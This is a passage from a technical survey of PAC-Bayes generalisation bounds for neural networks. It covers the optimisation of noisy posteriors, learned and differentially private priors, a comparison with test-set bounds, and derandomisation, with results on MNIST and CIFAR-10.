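Dziugaite and Roy give a different reason for centring the prior at w₀, based on symmetry. A prior centred at zero spreads its probability over all the copies of a network that differ only in how the hidden units are labelled. Random initialisation picks one labelling, and if SGD mostly keeps to it, the trained weights end up closer to w₀ than to the origin. They write that centring the prior at w₀ gave much better bounds, but they do not report the bounds for a zero-centred prior.

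In *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, Pitas (2019) trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST and first gave every weight the same noise in both the prior P and the posterior Q. Moving the prior's centre from zero to the initial weights was enough to make the vacuous bounds nonvacuous. Optimising a separate variance for each weight then brought little or no further improvement.

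This does not show that the second round of training is useless, because Pitas optimised only the variances and left the means at the trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy also optimised the means, which they say was necessary to get bounds as tight as theirs. On CIFAR-10, all of Pitas's bounds were vacuous, regardless of where the prior was centred.

### What the optimiser trades

Wider noise lowers the KL divergence, as long as it stays below the prior's own noise level, and it usually raises the training error. Pitas found that the loss around a trained network is close to quadratic over the distances that matter. Under this approximation there is a formula for the best compromise. If h is the curvature of the loss along one weight and κ is the amount by which one extra nat raises the objective, the best noise level satisfies

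1/s² = 1/σ² + h/κ.

A weight along which the loss is flat (h = 0) gets the prior's full noise, which adds nothing to the KL term in the bound. A weight with high curvature gets a variance of about κ/h, and the extra precision increases the KL term.

For the network with the bound of 0.161, κ is about 0.00002 at the end of training. At that value, the optimiser will raise the surrogate loss by one percentage point if doing so reduces the KL divergence by more than about 480 nats.

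The final compromise is very noisy. Its 5,144 nats, spread over 471,000 weights, average 0.011 nats per weight. The means can then lie at most 0.15 prior standard deviations from w₀ (as a root mean square), and only if the noise has not shrunk. If the means had not moved, the noise could have shrunk by only about a tenth, assuming it shrank equally in every weight. For a single weight, Q is hard to tell from the prior. Yet a network drawn from Q classifies about 97% of the digits correctly, while one drawn from a prior chosen without using the data should do no better than guessing.

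Dziugaite and Roy also checked how far the means had moved from the SGD weights, measuring distance in standard deviations of the noise. In every experiment with true labels, the SGD weights were closer to the mean of Q than all of 10,000 draws from Q. This test is lenient because, in so many dimensions, practically every draw lies about one standard deviation per weight from the mean. The means could therefore have moved almost that far and still passed. A later section discusses what the bound implies for the original SGD network.

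### Results with true and random labels

The table gives the results for all seven networks.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Training error of Q | Test error of Q | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
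| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

With true labels, the bounds are about five to six times the test error of the same noisy networks. They are loose but far below the 0.5 error of random guessing, and they grow slowly with network size. In the two-layer networks, going from 300 to 1,200 units per layer increases the number of weights more than sevenfold, but it increases the KL divergence by only 48% and the bound from 0.170 to 0.223. A bound based only on the number of parameters would have been vacuous for all of these networks.

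The last row is a control. Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with coin flips and trained for 120 passes, until SGD had reduced the training error to 0.007. The true error of any classifier on such labels is one half, so a method that produced a low bound here would be wrong. The KL divergence came out 39 times as large as for the same architecture with true labels. (The vacuous 1.352 in the table is the penalty √(B/2) alone, without the training error.)

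The control also shows the optimiser failing. Setting Q equal to P would have given a KL divergence of zero, a training error of about 0.5 and a bound of about 0.52, which is nearly the best possible for coin flips. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50%, but it had reached only 11% after 500,000 iterations. A poor bound can therefore mean that the network has memorised its data, that the optimiser has stopped at a poor solution, or both, and we cannot tell which from the bound alone.

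### What goes wrong in practice

The bound remains valid even when the optimiser fails, but a poor search makes it higher than necessary. A method that should give a bound of 0.16 can easily return one too high to be useful.

The 2017 paper describes the starting variances in two conflicting ways. In the text, the variance of each weight starts at the weight's absolute value. That is already a lot of noise, since a weight of 0.04 gets a standard deviation of 0.2. In the pseudocode, the logarithm of the standard deviation starts at the absolute value, so every standard deviation is at least 1. The version in the text is more plausible. For random labels, Dziugaite and Roy started with a tenth of the variance.

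Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues avoid the question by starting Q with the prior's mean and noise, but then the prior's noise level has to be right. They tried standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.1 and found that high values made training unstable and low values kept the optimiser from exploring the weight space. García-Pérez and colleagues still used essentially this set-up in 2025. Their prior had random centres and a single standard deviation, between 0.02 and 0.08, for the whole network, and Q had independent Gaussian noise.

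Optimisation can be slow. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 iterations for each network with true labels, and each iteration went through all 55,000 images because they did not use mini-batches at this stage. The original SGD training had needed 20 passes through the data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did use mini-batches, and their training converged after about 70 passes with learning rates between 0.005 and 0.01. It diverged at higher rates and was slow at lower ones.

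A run that seems to have converged may not have found the best variances. Pitas found that running the optimiser for longer made no difference to the MNIST bounds, but replacing the optimised variances with the formula for the quadratic approximation improved the bounds by 5–10%.

A more drastic failure is collapse to the prior. Setting Q equal to P makes the KL divergence zero, and early in training this can be the easiest way to lower the objective. When Hinton and van Camp (1993) applied the full penalty from the start, all the weights quickly became equal and the network predicted the same value for every molecule. This solution had a lower total objective than any other they found, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing the weights. They avoided the collapse by multiplying the penalty by 0.05 at first and raising the factor to 1 in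 steps.

The same trick is safe for a PAC-Bayes bound as long as the final calculation uses the full KL divergence. Starting from SGD weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did, should also help, because the means then already encode a useful solution for training to preserve under the noise.

In very wide networks, even the optimal Q may collapse. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) considers regression with one hidden layer, independent noise on every weight and a closely related objective from Bayesian statistics, which also adds a KL divergence to a data term. As the number of hidden units grows, the average prediction under the optimal Q tends to zero, whatever the data, because the KL term pulls the weights towards a prior with mean zero. A later version, *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022), proves that the KL divergence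 of the hidden layers from the prior shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

These theorems do not directly cover Dziugaite and Roy's set-up, which centres the prior on the initial weights, and their table shows no sign of collapse at 1,200 units per layer. But the theorems do make it doubtful that the method will keep working for arbitrarily wide networks.

The last difficulty is that the surrogate loss has no upper limit. The form of the theorem used here requires a loss between 0 and 1, but the logistic loss and its many-class counterpart, the cross-entropy, can grow so large that one confidently misclassified image dominates the objective. Dziugaite and Roy used the surrogate only for training and computed the final bound from the classification error, which is 0 or 1 for each image. This keeps the bound valid, but it means that the optimiser minimised a different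 quantity from the one reported.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also changed the loss. They set a minimum of 0.00001 on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which caps the cross-entropy at ln(100,000) = 11.5, and then divided by 11.5 so that the loss lies between 0 and 1. The rescaled loss is no longer an upper bound on the classification error, because a narrowly misclassified image counts as 1 in the error but may add as little as 0.06 (ln 2 divided by 11.5) to the loss. One of their networks for all ten digits, with a prior centred on random initial weights, had a certificate of 0.203 for the rescaled loss and 0.316 for the classification error. Anyone quoting such a bound therefore has to say which loss it is for.

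## Choosing the prior and the noise, and the comparison with a held-out test set

The 2017 bounds were five to six times as high as the test errors. Later work on the same handwritten digits, using all ten classes, reduced this ratio to about 1.5, mostly through better priors. These priors are centred on networks trained on part of the data. An obvious objection is that the data set aside for the bound could be used as an ordinary test set instead.

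### Four training objectives

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared four formulas for the optimiser to minimise. Let a be the surrogate loss of Q on the training data, and let c = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. The formulas are

- f_classic = a + √(c/2)
- f_quad = (√(a + c/2) + √(c/2))²
- f_lambda = a/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)), with λ between 0 and 2
- f_bbb = a + η KL(Q‖P)/n

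f_classic is essentially the objective of 2017. f_quad and f_lambda rest on a sharper version of Pinsker's inequality, (b−a)²/(2b) ≤ kl(a‖b), which beats the usual version as long as the true error b is below 1/4. The bound behind f_lambda holds for all λ at once, so the optimiser can adjust λ and Q in turn. f_bbb comes from Bayesian statistics and is not a PAC-Bayes bound. Its factor η weakens the KL penalty, and the experiments below used η = 0.1.

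For every objective, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed the final certificate for the classification error with the 2017 method and its failure probabilities. The objective therefore only determines which Q the certificate is for.

The MNIST experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 600 units and a convolutional network with four layers. With a data-free prior, centred on the random initial weights, f_quad gave the lowest certificates, 0.3155 for the fully connected network and 0.2165 for the convolutional one. The noisy networks had test errors of 0.092 and 0.051, while ordinary training reached 0.015 and 0.009. f_bbb came closer to ordinary training, with test errors of 0.029 and 0.015, but its certificates were 0.5516 and 0.3645. Its weak KL penalty lets the network fit the data better, but the certificate includes the resulting KL divergence at full weight.

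The objectives differ in how they trade training error against KL divergence. For the 2017 network with the bound of 0.161, f_classic accepts one more percentage point of training loss if that saves about 480 nats. Under the exact inverse, the saving would have to exceed 1,040 nats before the bound improved. f_classic therefore overprices the KL divergence and holds the network too close to the prior. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the exact inverse. If q = kl⁻¹(a, c), the gradient of q is proportional to

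[ln((1−a)/(1−q)) − ln(a/q)] × (gradient of a) + (gradient of c),

so the optimiser needs only the numerical value of q, which a binary search supplies.

The surrogate loss causes a further mismatch. In the data-free MNIST runs, the rescaled cross-entropy was only about 0.3 times the classification error, so even an exact objective gives errors too little weight. García-Pérez and colleagues correct this by multiplying the loss by a running estimate of the ratio between the two. For the fully connected MNIST network, f_quad without the correction gave a certificate of 0.425, and the exact objective with the correction gave 0.325. When they also tuned the weight of the KL term, the certificate reached 0.315 with f_quad, the exact objective and a third objective.

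Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained that figure in 2021 with the same architecture and plain f_quad, so the new objectives seem to make a good result easier to find without improving on it. On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues report certificates of 0.738 for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights and 0.758 for one with 316,000, compared with an error of 0.9 for random guessing. They call these the first nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but this is true only for data-free priors.

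In 2019, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari reported a much lower bound of 0.023 for the same fully connected MNIST architecture, using a data-free prior centred on random weights. This figure is suspect because Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with Rivasplata and colleagues. They got a mean bound of 0.303 over ten random seeds. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later published a similar figure of 0.3155.

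### Learning the prior from part of the data

The prior has to be independent only of the examples used to compute the bound, so one can train an ordinary network on m of the n examples, centre the prior on that network's weights, and then optimise Q using all n. The training error in the bound must come from the other n − m examples, and n − m replaces n in the formula for c.

A larger m brings the prior closer to where training ends, so the KL divergence falls, but the bound divides it by the number of remaining examples, which also falls. Even if the divergence is zero, the confidence term remains. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.025 and a training error of 0.01, the bound is at best 0.013 if 30,000 examples are kept for it, and 0.016 if 6,000 are kept. The best split depends on how quickly the KL divergence falls as m grows.

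Dziugaite and colleagues asked what the best possible prior would be for a given training method. They used the bound behind f_lambda with λ fixed in advance, because it is linear in the KL divergence. (With λ fixed, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2√n/δ).) Let Q(S) be the posterior that the method produces from a training set S, and let P* be the average of Q(S) over all training sets that the source could have supplied. For any prior P,

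average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = average of KL(Q(S)‖P*) + KL(P*‖P).

The last term is never negative, so P* gives the lowest bound on average. Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior because computing it requires knowing the data distribution. The remaining term is the mutual information I between the weights and the training set, which measures how much the weights reveal about the particular examples drawn.

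They then showed that a prior that has seen some of the data can beat even the oracle. Fix the first m examples and average Q(S) over the possible values of the rest. Let I_m be the average KL divergence from this new prior. The new prior gives a lower bound on average exactly when

I/n − I_m/(n−m) > λ × (error on the last n−m examples − error on all n) + ln(1/δ) × m/(n(n−m)),

where both errors are averages over training sets. The left-hand side is the saving in KL divergence per example. The right-hand side is the cost of estimating the error from fewer, and possibly harder, examples.

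If the training method treats all examples alike, the left-hand side cannot be positive. Because the examples are independent, the information each one shares with the weights, given the earlier examples, is at least as large as it was for the previous one. Leaving out the first m therefore removes the smallest contributions. Any advantage over the oracle prior must come from examples having unequal influence on the weights. Dziugaite and colleagues constructed such a case by training a linear classifier on 100 examples with a step size that shrinks as 1/t, so that early examples leave the most noise in the weights. The oracle prior gives a vacuous bound there, while a prior based on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 0.15.

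In practice the oracle prior is unavailable, so a prior trained on data is compared with one centred at a random initialisation, which is much easier to improve on. Dziugaite and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights. One network saw all n examples and the other saw only the first m, which both processed in the same order during the first pass. The relevant quantity is the squared distance between their final weights, divided by n − m. For a fully connected MNIST network, it was smallest when the prior used more than 20% of the data. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, less than 10% was enough.

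They also trained the prior on fresh examples from the same source in place of the missing ones. This approximates the oracle prior based on that portion. Once the portion reached 40%, the fresh data no longer brought the prior closer to the final weights.

Optimising Q against the bound worked better when a larger portion of the data was used to train the prior. For the fully connected MNIST network, a prior trained on 70% of the data lowered the mean bound from 0.303 to 0.031 and the test error from 0.116 to 0.022. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the best portion was about 90%, which gave an error near 0.20 and a bound near 0.23. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 0.16.

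### Certificates with learned priors

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on half the data by default, and also tried 70% on CIFAR-10. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, because the prior overfitted easily without it. Each table cell shows the certificate, then the test error of the noisy network.

| Data, network and prior | f_quad | f_lambda | f_classic | f_bbb |
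|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, data-free | 0.3155 / 0.092 | 0.3275 / 0.073 | 0.3304 / 0.141 | 0.5516 / 0.029 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 50% | 0.0279 / 0.020 | 0.0354 / 0.020 | 0.0284 / 0.023 | 0.0968 / 0.018 |
| MNIST, convolutional, data-free | 0.2165 / 0.051 | 0.2202 / 0.040 | 0.2277 / 0.087 | 0.3645 / 0.015 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 50% | 0.0155 / 0.010 | 0.0186 / 0.011 | 0.0166 / 0.012 | 0.0538 / 0.010 |
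| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 50% | 0.3034 / 0.245 | 0.3730 / 0.231 | 0.2901 / 0.254 | 0.8633 / 0.220 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, 70% | 0.2502 / 0.214 | 0.3128 / 0.208 | 0.2377 / 0.216 | 0.6965 / 0.198 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 50% | 0.2256 / 0.181 | 0.2737 / 0.174 | 0.2127 / 0.188 | 0.7566 / 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers, 70% | 0.1832 / 0.157 | 0.2177 / 0.154 | 0.1758 / 0.159 | 0.5858 / 0.151 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% | 0.2174 / 0.167 | 0.2707 / 0.162 | 0.1954 / 0.169 | 0.7066 / 0.155 |
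| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% | 0.1806 / 0.146 | 0.2121 / 0.144 | 0.1667 / 0.148 | 0.5572 / 0.141 |

On MNIST, learning the prior reduced the certificates of the three PAC-Bayes objectives by a factor of 9 to 14, far more than any change of objective did. On CIFAR-10, where the networks have 6 to 13 million weights, the certificates improve with depth.

f_classic gave the lowest certificates on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary Pinsker inequality, which is the tighter one for errors above 1/4. But the optimiser worked with the rescaled cross-entropy, which stayed below 0.1 for these runs. A likelier reason is that close to the prior, each extra nat raises f_classic nearly twice as much as f_quad, so f_classic hardly moves Q at all. With the nine-layer network and half the data, the KL divergence per example was 0.0035 for f_classic, 0.0089 for f_quad and 0.0611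 for f_lambda. f_lambda moved furthest of the three and had the lowest test error, but its certificate was the highest.

The certificates with learned priors also seem slightly too low. For the convolutional MNIST network, the reported training error is 0.0127 and 30,000 examples remain for the bound. With these values, the formula gives at least 0.0157, even if the KL divergence is zero, but the reported certificate is 0.0155. The published figures fit the formula closely if all 60,000 examples are counted, or all 50,000 for CIFAR-10. With the correct number of examples, 0.0155 becomes 0.016 to 0.017, and the lowest CIFAR-10 certificate rises from 0.1667 to between 0.171 and 0.176. These are ranges because the size of the KL divergence depends on which number of examples it was divided by. The comparison with data-free priors still holds by a wide margin, but anyone who quotes these certificates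 should recompute them.

### Learning the prior from all the data

It is also possible to learn the prior from all n examples and compute the bound on the same examples, provided that no single example influences the prior much. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, made this precise. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). For a prior P(S) chosen in this way, with probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

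kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The proof limits the factor by which a data-dependent prior can raise the probability that the bound fails. Up to a small additional probability, privacy keeps this factor below exp(k), where k is about nε²/2 and enters the bound like extra KL divergence. For n = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, the privacy terms come to about 310 nats at ε = 0.1 and about 27,900 nats at ε = 1, which would use up most of the 31,000 nats available to the 2017 digit classifier. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) states the theorem with a larger constant, which makes the main privacy term four times as large (2ε² per example instead of ε²/2).

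One way to choose a prior mean privately is to draw it from a Gibbs distribution, which favours weights with low training loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and β is the inverse temperature, a single draw is ε-differentially private with ε = 2β/n. For n = 55,000 and ε = 0.1, β can be at most 2,750.

Sampling exactly from such a distribution is infeasible for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every SGD step and approaches the Gibbs distribution over time. They proved that an approximate sample is good enough if it lies close to an exact one, but they had to assume that the algorithm gets that close and could not check this in their experiments. They also estimated the KL divergence by sampling. On MNIST, the estimated bound was 0.21 for a test error of 0.12 and 0.65 for a test error of 0.06, but neither value is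 a certified bound.

Splitting the data needs neither assumption, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used it to get a certificate of 0.028 with the same architecture. In theory, the private prior is attractive because it uses every example both to learn the prior and to compute the bound, but the noise needed for privacy seems to loosen the bound far more than giving up half the data would.

### The shape of the noise

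Almost all these experiments use independent Gaussian noise and a prior with one standard deviation for the whole network. The prior could instead have a separate standard deviation for each layer, chosen after seeing the data, from a grid like the one used in 2017. This would add about 12 nats per layer to the bound's complexity term, which is negligible. Choosing a separate standard deviation for each of 471,000 weights in the same way would add millions of nats.

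Dziugaite and colleagues estimated how far the choice of prior variance could lower the bound by giving each weight the variance that minimised its KL divergence after training. This makes the bound invalid. It fell substantially for a prior centred at initialisation but hardly changed for the best learned priors.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried Laplace noise, which has an equally simple KL formula. They saw no consistent difference overall, but with data-free priors the Laplace certificates for the convolutional MNIST network were higher under all four objectives (0.2425 for f_quad, compared with 0.2165 for Gaussian noise). This may be because, when training moves a weight's mean a small distance and leaves the noise unchanged, the KL divergence is twice as large for Laplace noise as for Gaussian noise of the same variance. Laplace noise gives a smaller KL divergence only when the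 mean moves more than about 1.8 standard deviations, and few weights can move that far before the bound stops being useful.

Correlated Gaussian noise could help where the loss is sensitive to a combination of weights. Suppose that raising two weights together changes the network a great deal, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Independent noise has to be small in both weights, but correlated noise can stay wide along the harmless direction. For such a pair, if the curvature along each weight is 100 times κ/σ² in the notation of the quadratic approximation, the lowest total cost falls from 4.6 to 2.7 nats. (The total counts the KL divergence and the rise in loss, converted to nats.)

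The KL divergence between correlated Gaussians with covariance matrices Σ for Q and Σ₀ for P still has a formula:

KL = ½ [ trace(Σ₀⁻¹Σ) + (μ−m)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(μ−m) − d + ln(det Σ₀ / det Σ) ].

With 471,000 weights, however, Σ has 111 billion distinct entries, so one would have to restrict it to a simpler form. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left other covariance structures to future work.

Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, kept independent Gaussian weights and changed the way the optimiser uses them. In each step they draw the weights of the hidden layers but not those of the last layer. Given the hidden activations h, every output of the network is then a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean Σmⱼhⱼ and variance Σsⱼ²hⱼ² plus the contribution of the bias. With two classes, the probability of an error has an exact formula,

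Φ((M_wrong − M_right) / √(V_wrong + V_right)),

where M and V are the means and variances of the two outputs and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With more classes, a simple sampling estimate replaces the formula. Unlike the error of a single sampled network, this probability changes smoothly with the means and standard deviations, so the optimiser can minimise the classification error directly and needs no surrogate loss.

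With a data-free prior, Clerico and colleagues lowered the convolutional MNIST network's certificate to 0.1348, from the 0.2165 of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Most of the improvement did not come from their method, since the standard method with a surrogate loss already gave them 0.1594 with f_quad and 0.1495 with the exact inverse. They tried different momentum values, prior variances and weights for the KL term, and halving that weight during training sometimes helped. But when Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used a much smaller weight, multiplying the KL term by 0.001, the f_quad certificate rose to 0.2824.

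With learned priors, Clerico and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0144 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they obtained 0.2066 for the nine-layer network, using half the data to learn the prior, and 0.1595 for the 15-layer network, using 70%.

### The test-set bound

For the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with the certificate of 0.2066, the penalty term that Clerico and colleagues report implies a total KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats. Optimising the posterior lowered the error on the reserved images from 0.1930 to 0.1912. Nearly all the learning had happened in training the prior, and the reserved half of the data had mainly served to measure its error. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, a learned prior amounts to a train-test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes, so they leave such priors out of their work.

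To get a test-set bound, we train one network without using n′ reserved examples, fix it, and count its errors k on them. The count follows a binomial distribution, so with confidence 1−δ the true error is at most the largest error rate p for which k or fewer errors would have probability at least δ. Inverting the binary kl gives a slightly looser bound, kl⁻¹(k/n′, ln(1/δ)/n′).

The convolutional MNIST network at the centre of the learned prior had a test error of 0.0104. At that rate, it would make 312 errors on the 30,000 reserved examples. This would give a binomial bound of 0.0115 and a kl bound of 0.0120, with the same failure probability as the PAC-Bayes certificates, 0.035. The reserved examples may be slightly harder than the test set, since the noisy network's reported error on them was 0.0127. Even at that rate, the binomial bound would be 0.0139. All three bounds are below the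 published PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.0155, and they apply to a fixed network without noise.

This result follows from the form of the bounds. If Q equals P, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound reduces to the kl version of the test-set bound with an additional ln(2√n′) in the numerator, which is 5.8 nats for 30,000 examples. Moving Q away from P increases the numerator further.

The usual reply is that PAC-Bayes lets all the data serve for both training and certification. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning, and a test set cannot do it. Whether it helps depends on the KL divergence. Suppose someone would otherwise reserve a fraction h of the n examples, and that both methods end up with the same observed error. A PAC-Bayes bound with a data-free prior and all n examples is lower than the kl version of the test-set bound only if

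KL(Q‖P) < ln(1/δ)/h − ln(2√n/δ).

For n = 60,000 and δ = 0.025, the right-hand side is 27 nats if the held-out fraction h is 10% and 359 nats if h is 1%. If h is one half, the right-hand side is negative, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the PAC-Bayes bound cannot be the tighter one. The convolutional network trained on MNIST with a data-free prior had a KL divergence of about 6,200 nats, far above all of these values.

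When data are plentiful, holding out a small test set reduces accuracy only slightly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the 15-layer CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way on 47,500 images and got a test error of 0.141. If the error rate were the same on 2,500 fresh images, the test-set bound would be about 0.155, which is lower than Clerico and colleagues' bound of 0.1595.

Small samples favour PAC-Bayes more, because withholding examples from training does more harm when there are few. With 30 examples and δ = 0.05, the same formula allows a KL divergence of 0.6 nats if the alternative is to reserve half the examples for testing, and 3.6 nats if it is to reserve a third. The classifier trained on all 30 should also make fewer errors, which allows a somewhat larger divergence. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* studied this case with simple one-dimensional problems, where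 even the prior and the form of the bound could be optimised. The PAC-Bayes bounds were about as good as the kl version of the test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds were still lower.

Using a test set to choose between networks also removes some of its advantage. Picking the best of 600 networks adds ln 600 = 6.4 nats to ln(1/δ), and this added term equals the KL divergence between a single network and a uniform prior over all 600. PAC-Bayes adds no such term for a search among posteriors, or for a search among priors that uses only the data reserved for the prior.

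Dziugaite and colleagues give a different defence. They accept that someone who only wants the tightest bound should use most of the data for training and a small test set for the guarantee. They argue that a test-set bound can show that a network works on new data but not why, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how well part of the data predicts the outcome of training on all of it. This is a good reason to study the bound when the posterior has moved a long way from the prior and the bound is still low. The argument is much weaker when the KL divergence is 1.8 nats, because the bound then reveals almost nothing about training beyond the prior, and the prior's own success on new data is measured on the reserved examples.

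## From the noisy network back to the network that was trained

Hardly anyone deploys a network that draws new weights for every prediction, and the noise also reduces accuracy. Derandomisation is the attempt to turn the bound for the stochastic network into one for a single fixed network. There are several methods, but most either raise the bound a great deal or certify a network that still differs from the one people trained.

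### Less noise

We could reduce the noise until a network drawn from Q hardly differs from the trained one. If every weight has the same noise variance σ² in both P and Q, the variance terms in the Gaussian formula cancel and

KL(Q‖P) = ‖μ − m‖² / (2σ²),

where μ − m is the vector from the prior's centre to the posterior's. Halving σ therefore quadruples the KL divergence. For the 2017 classifier, four times 5,144 nats would raise the bound from 0.161 to about 0.39 if the training error stayed at 0.028. Halving the noise again would give about 82,000 nats and a bound of at least 0.77, even with no training errors at all. Reducing the noise in Q alone is worse still. Starting from equal variances, one halving adds 0.32 nats per weight, or about 150,000 nats for the whole network.

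Ordinary networks stay accurate only if the noise is very small. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%. Much of the damage seems to come from the last layer. A simple classifier that compares the activations just before that layer still got 84% right under the same noise.

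Dziugaite and colleagues note that most attempts at nonvacuous bounds for SGD-trained networks fail at derandomisation, because it needs a posterior concentrated tightly around the SGD weights. They settle for better stochastic networks instead.

### Votes and single draws

Another option is to let many networks drawn from Q vote on each prediction. If the vote gets an input wrong, at least half of the networks got it wrong, because a class with more than half of the votes always wins. So for every input,

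(1 if the vote is wrong, 0 if it is right) ≤ 2 × (share of networks that are wrong).

Averaging over inputs shows that the error of the vote is at most twice the true error of Q, for two or more classes. The 2017 bound of 0.161 on the error of Q therefore gives a bound of 0.322 on the error of the vote.

The factor of two is a worst case. Suppose 51% of the networks are wrong on the same tenth of the inputs and none are wrong elsewhere. Q then has an error of 5.1% and the vote has an error of 10%. If the share is 49% instead, Q's error is 4.9% and the vote is never wrong. In practice, votes usually have lower error than their average member, but we can't prove this with the factor-of-two argument.

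For a linear classifier with two classes, a bound on the majority vote is also a bound on the classifier with weights μ, the centre of Q. The score is linear in the weights, so Gaussian noise raises it as often as it lowers it, and the vote always agrees with that classifier. A deep network's score is not linear in its weights, so the vote and the central network can differ.

We can also draw one network from Q, keep it, and bound its error directly. As in the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, let f(w) be n times the binary kl between the training error and the true error of the network w. Averaging exp(f(w)) × P(w)/Q(w) over draws from Q gives the average of exp(f(w)) under P, whose mean over training sets is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality to the training set and the draw together gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

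kl(training error of w ‖ true error of w) ≤ (ln(Q(w)/P(w)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, published in 2020 by Omar Rivasplata and three co-authors, contains a general theorem of this form. People call such bounds single-draw or disintegrated bounds. They replace the KL divergence with the logarithm of the density ratio at the weights drawn from Q. The average of that logarithm under Q is the KL divergence.

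With equal variances in P and Q, the logarithm varies around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of √(2 KL), which is 101 nats for the 2017 classifier. A draw two standard deviations above the average would raise the bound only from 0.161 to about 0.165, if the drawn network's training error were also 0.028. We also only have to count the training errors of one network, instead of averaging over 150,000.

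The drawn network still has the noise, so it performs like the stochastic network, not the SGD network. We can't treat the SGD weights as the draw just because they lie near the centre of Q, since in 471,000 dimensions almost every draw lies far from the centre. We also have to choose Q before drawing, and keeping the best of several draws adds the same small penalty as trying several priors.

Applying the formula to the SGD distribution itself would require its density only at the final weights, but nobody has a formula for that density either.

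### Using the network's resilience to noise

Perturbation arguments use noise only inside the proof. The margin of a network on an image is its output for the correct class minus its largest other output, so a misclassified image has a margin of zero or less. If noise changes every output by less than γ/2, it changes the margin by less than γ. Therefore

true error of the trained network ≤ (probability that a noisy copy has a margin below γ) + p,

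where p is the probability, over new images and noise, that some output changes by γ/2 or more. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term using the training images. But p also concerns new images, and a network that is resilient to noise on its training images might not be resilient elsewhere.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds*, avoid this difficulty with a worst-case calculation. Each layer can magnify a change in its input by at most its spectral norm, so the product of these norms limits the effect of the noise on any image. But the product grows quickly with depth, so the proof allows only a tiny amount of noise in deep networks.

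Related norm-based quantities can be very large. Gonon and colleagues computed the L¹ path-norm, which sums the absolute products of weights along all paths through a network and is never larger than a corresponding product of layer norms. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it was 1.3 × 10³⁰, but their bound would need it to be about 10 to be informative. Pruning the network 19 times reduced it to about 10¹⁷. In *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain evaluated another norm-based bound and found that it limited the error to at most 3 million on MNIST and 4 × 10¹⁹ on CIFAR-10.

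*Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) replaces the worst case with conditions that one can check on the training data. It proves that layers that dampen noise on the training images probably also dampen it on new images. The resulting bound applies to the original network and does not grow with the product of spectral norms.

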